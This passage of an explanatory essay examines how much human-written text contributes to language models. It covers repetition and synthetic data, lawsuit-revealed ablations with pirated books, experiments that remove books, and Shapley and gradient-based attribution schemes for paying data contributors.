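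Repeating training text can also harm a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each extra pass through the same text did more damage than the one before, because the model increasingly memorised the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Stronger weight decay, a standard remedy for memorisation, cut the damage by about 70%.

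Repeating text hurt larger models more than smaller ones. When Chai and Xiong trained models on one billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with two billion. Repetition also became harmful sooner with code than with ordinary web text. Fresh human text may therefore become harder to replace if models keep growing faster than the supply of such text.

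### Synthetic text and the people behind it

Developers can also have a model rewrite the old text. Qin and colleagues used a small model to turn each document into as many as 16 new versions, such as tables or lists of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, this worked better than repeating the original text for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but worse for models with more than about 190 million. Their extrapolation suggests that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at seven billion parameters and above.

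Other methods may do better. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on synthetic text based on a small human collection worked better than repeating the collection, though it took 2.6 times as much computation in total. Developers are already using rewritten text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion synthetic tokens for training Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing selected web documents.

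Rewriting is cheap because the original writers have already done most of the work. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens that a small model produced by rewriting web pages, using about 14,700 hours of chip time. At an illustrative $3 an hour, that costs about $44,000. Paying people to write that much at Kandpal and Raffel's rates would cost about $780 million. *BeyondWeb* (2025) contrasts rewriting with asking a model to write from scratch, which requires the model to supply the knowledge.

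That knowledge still comes largely from human writing, and outside writers' work is hard to exclude even in an experiment. For its tests with scarce data, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) used rewriting models pretrained only on the small set of documents they would rewrite. But the researchers taught these models to follow instructions using 4,000 examples from GLM-5.2, a much larger model trained on other people's writing.

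Some synthetic data contains new information. If a model writes a thousand programs and the developer keeps those that pass a set of tests, the results show which programs pass, which no human writer had recorded. The more of this information a dataset contains, the less accurate it is to call the dataset a reworking of human writing.

Synthetic text doesn't yet remove the need for a stock of human text either. When models train on other models' output over several generations, rare material disappears first, as *Context Collapse* (2026) explains, though keeping the original human text in the mixture limits the drift. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that limiting it takes more human text than earlier work implied. A single round of training on synthetic text is less risky. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that it need not harm a model, although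 textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of the problem. So synthetic text can lower the value of one more human page while the total value of human writing stays high.

Whether developers still owe the writers anything is a separate question from whether they still depend on them. A baker who buys flour owes the farmer nothing if the miller paid for the grain. If the miller took the grain without paying, the farmer still has a claim, though people may disagree about whether it extends to the baker. Similarly, if the developer of the generating model had paid the writers for this use, a second developer that trained on its output would owe them nothing. If nobody paid, switching to synthetic text can at most protect the second developer, and it can't cancel whatever the first developer owes.

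It may do so mainly by hiding the evidence. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) warns that each generation of models makes the human sources harder to trace. Even the model that wrote a passage can be hard to identify. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tried to identify which model had written passages about financial risk. The method was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style. Finding the people whose writing had trained those models would be harder still.

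## What experiments find when books and other sources are removed

Scaling laws don't distinguish between sources of text. To find out what a particular source adds, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether the training text includes it, then give both the same tests. Developers routinely run these experiments, called ablations, but publish few of the results. Some of the most informative results became public only because of a lawsuit.

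### Meta's tests with pirated books

Richard Kadrey and twelve other writers sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. They lost on the training claim, but their evidence included an internal Meta document about ablations. Business Insider's *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) describes two of them. Meta's researchers replaced part of Llama's training text with books from LibGen, a pirate library, and trained the model again. Science, technology and fiction books together raised its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, by 4.5%. Fiction alone raised it by 6%. On SIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, the gains reached 5.5%.

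The books replaced other text, so a formula that only counts tokens would predict no change. Any real gain must come from the kind of text. The tests compared books with the text they replaced, which helps a developer decide what to train on but doesn't show what Llama would lose if the books were removed and not replaced.

Books are plausibly better training data than the average web page. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes one of Meta's own experts, who called books "long but consistent". A novel keeps one style and one set of characters for hundreds of pages, so a model trained on it gets practice using information from much earlier in a text. Books also tend to have better grammar than the web.

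Business Insider translates a 5% gain on BoolQ into almost 800 more correct answers out of 15,942 questions. That is right only if the gain is in percentage points and Meta used every question. Researchers usually score models on a subset of 3,270 questions, where five points would be about 160 answers. If a model gets 80% of those right, random variation in which questions were included gives its score a standard error of about 0.7 points. A gain of 4.5 or 6 points is too large to be explained by that variation, but the 1.5-point gap between the two tests could easily be chance, so there is little reason to conclude that the science books did harm.

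Two models trained on the same text can also get different scores, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the gain was due to chance. The report gives results for only two benchmarks, so a reader can't check whether the books made Llama worse at something else.

One BoolQ question is whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. Plenty of websites discuss this, and BoolQ in its standard form supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, so Business Insider seems wrong to present the answer as something a model could realistically learn only from Tolkien's books. If books helped Llama on BoolQ, they probably did so by improving its reading comprehension, and it didn't need to remember any particular book.

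### What one book is worth

Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) calls any individual book's contribution to a model's performance "infinitesimally small and negligible", and concludes that a market for licensing such books as training data is unlikely to form. According to Vanity Fair, one of Meta's expert witnesses found that a single book changed Llama's performance on standard benchmarks by "less than 0.06%", which the witness described as "no different from noise".

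Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University who works on the value of data, discussed the number soon after it appeared. Vincent notes that it means little unless readers also know the size of the model, the length of the training run, the details of the benchmarks and how much results usually vary between runs.

On 3,270 questions, 0.06 percentage points is two answers, far below what such a test can detect, so the witness was right to call it noise. But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none, and it certainly doesn't show that many such effects would add up to nothing.

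The average book must also add much less than 0.06 points, because a thousand books at that rate would add 60 points, and a yes/no test has only 50 points between guessing and a perfect score. If 100,000 books together raised a score by six points, the average would be 0.00006 points per book, a thousandth of the witness's figure. Meta's internal results are therefore compatible with its argument in court.

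### Testing finished models from outside

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with a particular book left out of its training data, so in *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) looked for a natural experiment. They used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser had packaged for training language models. Their sample had 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3.

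For each book, they took up to 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hid the name and asked six models to fill it in. Their instructions to the models included the example "Stay gold, [MASK], stay gold", where the answer is Ponyboy. People score about zero on tests like this because the passage rarely reveals the name. A model that does better has probably seen the book, or at least a quotation from it.

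Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. The pirates may have chosen popular books, which models also know from reviews and fan sites. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication. Books3 is full of books from the early 2010s and has few from after 2018, so a book from 2018 is much more likely to be in it than one from 2022. If the year affects a model's accuracy *only* through Books3, the effect of inclusion is

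effect = (difference in accuracy between years) ÷ (difference in the chance of inclusion between years)

Suppose books from one year are 40 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than books from another, and a model's accuracy on them is 1.1 points higher. Only 40 in every 100 books account for that difference, so inclusion is worth 1.1 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.8 points. The study's actual method, known as instrumental variables, applies this idea to all the years at once. It produced these results:

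| Model | Average accuracy | Gain from inclusion in Books3 | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, larger model | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4% | 0.1 points | none detectable |

The last column, which people quote, makes the effect sound larger than it is. The 23% gain for GPT-3.5 means about three more correct names per hundred passages. The estimates for Claude and Gemini are much less certain than those for the GPT models. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.0 points.

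Less popular books gained more from being in Books3. This fits the argument about substitutes, since a model can learn the names in a famous novel from thousands of other pages but may have no other source for the names in an obscure one. For the most popular books, those with over 1,000 Goodreads reviews, the estimated effect was negative. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling and suggest that access to the full text might hurt.

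Another explanation is that publication year affects accuracy in other ways. The most famous books include old classics, which are widely quoted but come from years that Books3 barely covers. Models would do well on these classics without Books3, which would lower the estimate of Books3's effect. A similar problem could raise the estimates for other books, because a book from 2022 had very little time to collect reviews and quotations before developers gathered their training text. Jia and Nagaraj controlled for popularity on Goodreads, and the results hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But Goodreads reviews are a rough measure of how much text about a book was online when a given model was trained.

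The choice of comparison books may have had the opposite effect. Jia and Nagaraj wrote their questions from the full text of every book, which they got from LibGen. If a developer had also trained on LibGen, its model would have seen the comparison books as well as those in Books3, and the gap would shrink. A small "Books3 effect" could therefore mean that a model learned little from pirated books, or that it also learned from many pirated books outside Books3.

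### Does remembering a book make a model better?

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag doesn't dispute that Books3 left a trace in these models, but objects that *Cloze Encounters* calls the result "performance". An earlier paper, *Speak, Memory* (2023), had used the same name test to find out which books ChatGPT had memorised. Sag argues that recalling a hidden name shows "almost nothing" about whether a model is good at translating, summarising or following instructions. Better statistics can't fix this, because they only clarify what changed the score, which would still measure recall rather than those abilities.

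The study's own numbers support Sag. GPT-4o was much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo but did slightly worse on the name test, so its greater usefulness didn't come from better recall of names in novels.

Sag may go a little too far. Some users do want a model to know what is in a particular book, and for an obscure book the text may be the only source. Sag also concedes that predicting text well is probably broadly linked to being useful. Jia and Nagaraj say that the test is narrow and that more work would have to connect it with general usefulness. But they also write, less cautiously, that they can refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on performance.

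The study can't refute Meta's claim as Meta stated it, because it measured how a book affects answers to questions about that same book, where the effect should be largest. Meta's witness measured how a book affects scores on general benchmarks. A book may help a model a great deal with questions about its own contents and not at all with general benchmarks.

### Training without protected text

With enough computing power, researchers can run the experiment that Jia and Nagaraj had to approximate. The National Library of Norway, which has a large digital collection of Norwegian books and newspapers, worked with university researchers to test what copyrighted text adds to Norwegian models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with and without material that publishers control, then compared them on a varied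 set of Norwegian tasks. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

This is better evidence than the name test, because the researchers chose what went into each model and tested a range of abilities. But protected text should matter more than usual in Norwegian, because Norwegian has far less free text than English. A model trained without the newspapers has fewer other places to learn the same things. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to English.

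The result for fiction is hard to reconcile with Meta's, where fiction produced the larger gain on BoolQ. The languages, the tests and the rest of the training text all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Novels may teach a model to follow a long story but prepare it poorly for questions about Norwegian history. Few people would accept a scheme that paid strictly by marginal contribution, since on these results it would owe Norway's novelists nothing and, taken literally, would charge them.

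*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) left out *all* text that lacked an open licence or public-domain status. Kandpal and Raffel, who made the replacement-cost estimate, compiled this eight-terabyte collection with Lester and many others from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and encyclopaedias. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing power and a great deal of unlicensed text.

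So a developer in 2023 could have built a model of roughly that quality without using any text whose owners had reserved their rights. This counts against the claim that language models are impossible without protected text, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier models. Llama 1 and 2 were far from the frontier by 2025, and Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, did much better after training on about 36 trillion tokens. There is far less open text than that. Training the Common Pile models already required repeating some of it, and a larger model would have to repeat it more often or depend on synthetic text.

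The training data in the experiment still came from people. Volunteers wrote the encyclopaedia articles in the Common Pile, programmers wrote the code and scientists wrote the papers. The experiment removed text whose owners hadn't given general permission to reuse it. It therefore doesn't show that a developer can do without people's work, but it does show how far a developer can replace one set of writers with another set who agreed to share their work, often on condition that they get credit.

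The writers who sued Meta made a similar argument. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) points out that Meta had itself developed "non-LibGen" models, and says that pirated books only made its models "marginally better" than some competitors'. Meta was arguing that it needed whole books for a legitimate purpose, and the writers wanted to show that it had alternatives. Both sides had a legal reason to make the books look unimportant, but Meta played down each book individually, while the writers compared Llama with a version trained on other text.

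If customers pick whichever model is slightly ahead, even a "marginally better" benchmark score could bring in a lot of revenue, at least until competitors train on the same books.

### How large a group to remove

These experiments removed different amounts of text: a single book, a collection of fiction, a nation's newspapers, or every text without an open licence. This helps explain why their results differ on how much protected text matters. Vincent's main point about the 0.06% figure is that someone must choose the size of the group before the experiment begins, and that this choice largely determines the result.

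Removing one book treats its author as someone who would bargain individually with Meta. At the other extreme, removing everything that anyone has written would make the model useless, and all of its performance would be credited to an imaginary coalition of all writers. Vincent considers both extremes unrealistic and would rather see figures for whole sectors of the economy, groups of firms, single firms and perhaps some interest groups.

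Mark Zuckerberg's remark about the work of most individual creators is a claim about the first extreme, and Vincent accepts it as such in a 2024 essay. But Zuckerberg also said that publishers overestimate the value of their content, and suggested that Meta might leave out anyone who objected. That is a claim about larger groups, which needs separate evidence.

Some of these groups are very large. Jia and Nagaraj cite figures showing that Books3 includes over 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 7,000 from Macmillan, together about a quarter of the collection. Nobody has published a test of what a model loses without the books from one of these publishers, or from all three. Removing all three publishers' books as a group would also mean assuming that publishers can act for their authors, but the court found that the right to license a book for AI training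 usually belongs to the author.

Better measurement can settle the right group size for some purposes. An engineer who wants to remove mislabelled examples can try several ways of grouping the data and keep the one that produces the best model. Deciding what people should be paid has no such check. Vincent argues that the appropriate group then depends on how well the creators can coordinate and bargain, which can't be learned by measuring the model.

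The measured contribution of a set of books can therefore depend on who owns them. Suppose that removing any one of three publishers' books lowers a model's score by half a point, because the other two publishers' books contain much of the same information, but removing all three publishers' books lowers it by four points. The publishers' contributions add up to 1.5 points when measured separately, but would be measured as four points if the publishers merged, even though the model, the books and the readers stayed the same.

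Vincent's proposal makes sense for predicting a negotiation, where a merged publisher could withhold more. It is less convincing as an account of who *created* the model's value, since a novelist's work doesn't become more useful to Llama when the publisher merges with another. Crediting the work itself requires a rule that doesn't depend on how contributors are grouped, and removing one group at a time can't provide one.

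## Sharing credit among the sources of data

A leave-one-out measurement treats each source as if it were added last, after the model had learned from all the others. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for cooperative games that averages each contributor's added value over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Computer scientists now apply the rule to training data, with the sources as players and the model's performance as the winnings.

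### The Shapley value

Suppose there are n sources, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on only the sources in some group S. The Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of sources in S, and the sum covers every group that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which the members of S, and no other sources, arrive before i.

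*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four conditions behind this rule, which is the only one that satisfies them all. The sources' values must add up to the whole improvement over a model trained on none of them. Two sources that would add the same amount to any group of other sources must get the same value. A source that never adds anything must get nothing. If performance is the sum of scores on several tasks, a source's value must be the sum of its values on those tasks.

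Suppose two forum archives, A and B, contain the same answers, and a model scores 60 whether it is trained on A, B or both. A third archive, C, covers something else and adds 40 to the score in whatever order the archives are added.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
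| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **30** | **30** | **40** |
| **Leave-one-out value** | **0** | **0** | **40** |

The model needs only one of A and B, so the leave-one-out values leave 60 of the 100 points unassigned. The Shapley values assign all 100.

Giving A and B equal credit seems reasonable if two groups of people wrote the same answers independently. It seems less reasonable if B copied A, but the formula uses only the model's performance, so it gives the same result either way. It also rewards copying. If A's owner enters a second copy under another name, the three copies get 20 each, so A's owner has 40 and B's has 20. If A's owner had nine copies in the calculation, they would get 54. Deleting duplicates beforehand would catch exact copies but could miss careful paraphrases.

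Shapley values also depend on how the sources are grouped. In the example of the three publishers, removing one publisher's books lowers the model's score by half a point, and removing all three publishers' books lowers it by four points. If any one publisher's books would add 2.5 points on their own, each publisher's Shapley value is 1.33. If two of the publishers merged, their combined Shapley value would fall from 2.67 to 2.5, and the third publisher's would rise to 1.5. The merged publishers' combined leave-one-out value would rise instead, although the books are the same.

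### Too many models to train

An exact calculation requires training a separate model on every possible group of sources, and n sources form 2^n groups. Three sources need eight models, counting the one trained on none of them. The 30 sources in the Common Pile, the open-licence collection, would need more than a billion.

The usual shortcut is to draw some orders at random, add the sources one at a time in each order, and average what each source adds. For 30 sources, 64 random orders take at most 1,920 training runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Even a few dozen runs would be infeasible for a frontier model, so researchers train much smaller models instead and assume that the sources would rank similarly in the large one.

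*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out another drawback of retraining. Because training involves random choices, repeated retraining measures a source's average contribution over many possible models. But a writer who wants a royalty presumably cares about the particular model that the company sells.

### Scores from gradients

Most data attribution methods avoid retraining and use a model's gradients instead. The gradient for a piece of text is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, each showing how the loss on that text would change if that parameter changed slightly. If a training document and an output have similar gradients, training on the document made the output more probable.

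The simplest score multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With only two parameters, a document with gradient (2, −1) and an output with gradient (3, 1) give a score of 6 − 1 = 5, so the document made that output more probable. For an output with gradient (−3, 1), the same document scores −7, so it made that output less probable.

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training. It includes a correction for the way the loss curves around the model's final parameters. This correction uses a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the table has a billion billion entries, so TRAK, EK-FAC, LoGra and TrackStar approximate it in different ways.

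All of these scores approximate leave-one-out values, so better approximations can't fix the duplicate problem. Even a perfectly accurate score for A would be about zero.

In practice, the scores are also less accurate when many documents contain the same information. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the source documents for each fact were known. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods did poorly throughout. An ordinary keyword search did well, because each invented fact had a distinctive name.

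Part of the trouble is that the standard gradient for a token is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, only 1% of the signal remains. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. But their test only measured how well the method found documents that stated a fact, which is easier than predicting how much worse the model would be without those documents.

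### Following the training run

Another group of methods tracks the training process itself. At each step, the training software updates the model using a small batch of texts. Because each update is small, the method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues can estimate a text's effect from the gradients at that moment:

effect of a text at one step ≈ learning rate × (gradient of the text · gradient of the test material)

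The learning rate sets the size of each update. A text's score is the sum of its effects over all the steps, and the scores of all the texts add up to roughly the model's total improvement on the test material.

The researchers tried the method on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, using a public text collection called the Pile with its copyrighted parts removed. The quick version of the method hardly slowed training, while a more accurate version about doubled the training time. About 16% of the texts had negative scores. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the scores can identify bad training text, but weaker evidence that a text with twice the score of another deserves twice the credit.

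The method also departs from Shapley's idea by averaging over possible orders only within each batch. It otherwise takes the texts in the order used in training, which matters for payment. If archive A comes early and archive B late, the model may have little left to learn from B, and A gets most of the 60 points. Reversing the order would favour B. The effect would be milder in a real run, where a model doesn't learn a whole archive in one step, but two people who wrote equally useful pages could still get different scores.

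The equation above assumes a basic training procedure, stochastic gradient descent. Developers mostly use Adam, which rescales each update according to earlier ones. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found that scores calculated for the basic procedure had a correlation of only 0.11 with contributions under Adam. They also estimated Shapley values by retraining with each procedure, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.06. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since retraining estimates for single examples are unstable. Still, if a writer's score depends on which procedure an engineer chose, it is hard to see the score as a property of the writing.

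Their corrected method's estimates have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effect of a single update, which is much easier to predict than the effect of retraining without the text. They also ran a test with retraining, in which they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of 5,000 examples from a small classifier's training set. The retrained classifier's accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%. When they removed 20%, the gap was about three questions out of 872. In their experiments on finding source texts, the language model had 82 million parameters.

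Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead worked out how to calculate the influence function exactly. Their method goes backwards through the entire training run and tracks how each document's effect passes through later updates. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the method predicts the effects of removing training data almost perfectly and takes about as much computation as the training run.

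That computation must be repeated for each output under study. A developer could perhaps do this for one overall benchmark score, but not for every answer a chatbot gives. The method also needs a training recipe in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the method's validity depends on the recipe. For methods that approximate the training path, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that the learning rate and the length of the run govern one of the main kinds of error. Frontier runs are far longer than the runs in such tests.

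### From documents to contributors

People and companies usually own many documents, so a payment scheme has to turn document scores into a score for each contributor. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that adding up the scores, the obvious method, doesn't give the documents' combined effect. They describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues tried to reduce a 160-million-parameter model's toxic output by removing the documents with the most influence on that output. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

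In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) compared scores for whole contributors to image models. They calculated each contributor's score, then trained models on random halves of the contributors and checked whether the groups with higher total scores produced better models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Small photos, image quality | Paintings, aesthetic score | Fashion photos, variety |
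|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.48 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Shapley, with a slimmed-down model | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| SurrogateSHAP | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

For the small photos, the researchers retrained the model from scratch and treated each of 20 categories as a contributor. The paintings came from 258 Post-Impressionist artists and the fashion photos from 100 brands. For both, they fine-tuned a model already trained on other people's pictures, so the last two columns show what the artists and brands added to that model and don't cover the pictures used to build it.

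SurrogateSHAP estimates the value of a group of artists without training a separate model for each group. It has the finished model generate images only in those artists' styles, then scores the images. It repeats this for several hundred groups, fits a simple formula to the scores, and uses the formula to calculate Shapley values.

The method's weakness is that the finished model has still learned from everyone. If Cézanne's paintings improved the model's imitations of Gauguin, leaving Cézanne's name out of the requests doesn't remove that benefit. The method beat the alternatives in all three columns, but a correlation of 0.39 would be an unreliable basis for an artist's income.

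### Paying by score

Wang, Deng and colleagues propose paying copyright owners a royalty on each output. They measure the performance of a model trained on group S by the logarithm of the probability that it would produce the same output x:

v(S) = log p_S(x)

One way to divide credit is to calculate each data owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero, and divide each value by the total. If a customer pays $1 for a picture and four artists have values of 3, 1, 1 and 0, the artists get 60, 20, 20 and 0 cents, before the developer takes any share.

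They tested this on paintings by four artists, including Monet and Picasso, and on four brands' logos. Four owners form only 16 groups, so the researchers could fine-tune a model on each group. A painter's share was highest for pictures in their own style. The researchers also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model on combinations of five text collections. For a medical abstract, the collection of other medical abstracts had the highest value, while the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value.

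One result counts against the scheme more than Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the image model for a Coca-Cola logo, although Coca-Cola was not one of the four brands in the scheme. Those brands, Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, got nearly equal shares. The researchers regard this as the right outcome because it favours none of the four. But the shares must add up to 100%, so each brand would collect about a quarter of the royalty for a logo to which it had contributed almost nothing. Dividing by the total hides the fact that all four values were tiny. The researchers do concede that Shapley's first condition, that the values add up to the total, loses its meaning once the values become ratios.

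Music offers a harder test, because it involves more contributors and noisier scores. In the scheme of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, a musician gets

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attribution score × revenue

The royalty rate is a tracking value divided by a measure of how much the musician dislikes unpredictable income. The tracking value, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the score tracks the musician's true contribution. A musician whose tracking value is 0.5 and whose dislike of unpredictable income is 2 would get a rate of 25%.

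Current scores are not nearly good enough for that. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogues of 22 musicians, then trained 22 more versions, each without one catalogue. They compared the measured differences with the scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for image and audio models. For the typical musician, the tracking value was about 0.05, which gives a royalty rate of about 2.4%. At most one of the 22 musicians had scores precise enough to make royalties the better arrangement. None of the 100 artists did in a second experiment, which used written melodies.

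The scores had the wrong sign for six musicians with EK-FAC and three with D-TRAK. The two methods ranked musicians about equally well, but their scales differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. This difference in scale hardly matters to a researcher who wants a ranking, but it would greatly change a royalty proportional to the score. A platform could rescale the scores, but only after running retraining experiments to find out by how much.

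In Zhang and colleagues' model, a platform that cared only about profit would pay musicians a fixed fee even if its scores were fairly accurate, because musicians would demand extra money for accepting an uncertain income. Royalties make sense in the model only if somebody also wants payments to follow contributions. But the model defines a musician's true contribution as the leave-one-out value, so two musicians with interchangeable catalogues would each have a true contribution near zero, however precisely it was measured.

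For text, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, suggest the formula

price = base price × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

where β sets the premium for quality. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures of text quality with leave-one-out, influence and Shapley estimates. They report that adding copies of noisy text didn't move it to the top of their ranking. The price still depends on the number of tokens, though. With β at 1, a source that doubles its length by copying and sees its score fall from 0.5 to 0 would earn a third more than before.

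The experiment used 12 training examples for each of three subjects and a simple classifier in place of a language model. Leave-one-out estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the benchmark, but the benchmark was itself a leave-one-out calculation with the same classifier. The Shapley estimates had a correlation of −0.04, which is not evidence against them, since they measure something else.

The influence scores had a correlation of −0.93. Xu, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the tiny sample and errors in the approximation. A more likely explanation is that their formula measures the change in the model's error, so helpful text gets a negative number and they should have reversed the sign. As written, the formula would lower the price of useful sources.

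### What counts as performance

Someone has to choose v, the measure of performance, before any of these calculations can begin. In the experiment with Post-Impressionist paintings, v was the average rating from an automatic aesthetic scorer, and the artists who ranked highest painted warm, atmospheric pictures. If the scorer had been trained on other people's tastes, different artists might have ranked highest, even with the same paintings and image model.

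Even the choice of units can greatly change how much each source is paid. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of producing a certain correct answer without sources A and B, 0.1% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 100% with both. If credit is based on the logarithm of the chance, as in the royalty proposal, A's share is 25% and B's is 75%, because A always multiplies the chance by 10 and B always multiplies it by 1,000. If credit is based on the chance itself, the Shapley shares are 45% for A and 55% for B. Shapley's conditions don't determine which of the two measures to use.

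How much a source contributes also changes over time. Matlin and colleagues point out that text that helped a model acquire an ability may add little afterward, while other text becomes useful only after the model has learned the basics. A score from last year's training run may therefore describe a past contribution fairly well but be a poor guide to what a developer should buy next.

### Authors, outputs and revenue

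The experiments start with labelled contributors, such as 22 musicians or 258 artists named in captions. Most of the web lacks such labels. The retired engineer may have answered the leap-year question under a username, a moderator may have corrected the answer, and three other sites may have copied it. A developer that kept only the text of the page could calculate a score for it but would not know whom to pay.

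Outsiders can't make up for this because, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, commercial developers don't disclose their training data. Outsiders can search the web for text that resembles an output, but a resemblance doesn't show that the model relied on that text. A text with a large measured influence may also look unrelated to the output. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts that shared only a general topic with one in the training set, the original still ranked about 142nd out of 320,000 for measured influence, on average. In one example, the original was an encyclopaedia article about a band's new line-up and the new text was a story about a violinist who takes up jazz.

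They conclude that some owners should get royalties even when an output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking shows that the article was relevant, but not that its effect was large, and 141 other texts ranked higher. Some contributors may also want something other than money. Wührl and colleagues give the example of academics, who may let models use their work for free but need citations for their careers.

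The biggest gap is between how much data influences a model's outputs and how much revenue it earns. Ordinary web pages that teach a model to spell influence nearly everything it writes, but no customer pays extra for spelling, because every competing model can do it. A rare equipment manual might affect one answer in ten million and still be the reason a manufacturer renews a large contract. Most attribution scores would rank the web pages, taken together, far above the manual.

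Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of an output is only a stand-in for revenue. Sharing revenue by Shapley's rule would require v(S) to be what the company would have earned with a model trained on S alone. Those earnings depend on prices, customers and competitors' training data, so a developer couldn't determine them even by training all 2^n models.

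## Dividing value between data, computing power and researchers

Attribution scores divide credit only among the people whose text or pictures a model trained on. A developer's revenue also depends on its chips and researchers, and data, chips and researchers are each worth little without the other two. Economists have argued since the 1890s about how to divide the value of a product among inputs like these.

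### Paying each input its marginal product

A production function is a formula for how much output each combination of inputs yields. A common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = A × K^a × L^b

Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital, which for an AI developer mostly means computing power. A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponents are elasticities, so if a is 0.6, then 1% more computing power raises output by about 0.6%.

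The marginal product of computing is the output that one more unit adds while the staff stays the same. In this function it equals aY/K. If the developer pays that amount for each of its K units, it spends aY on computing, so the exponent a is computing's share of output. With exponents of 0.6 for computing and 0.4 for staff, and an output of $100 million, $60 million goes to computing and $40 million to staff.

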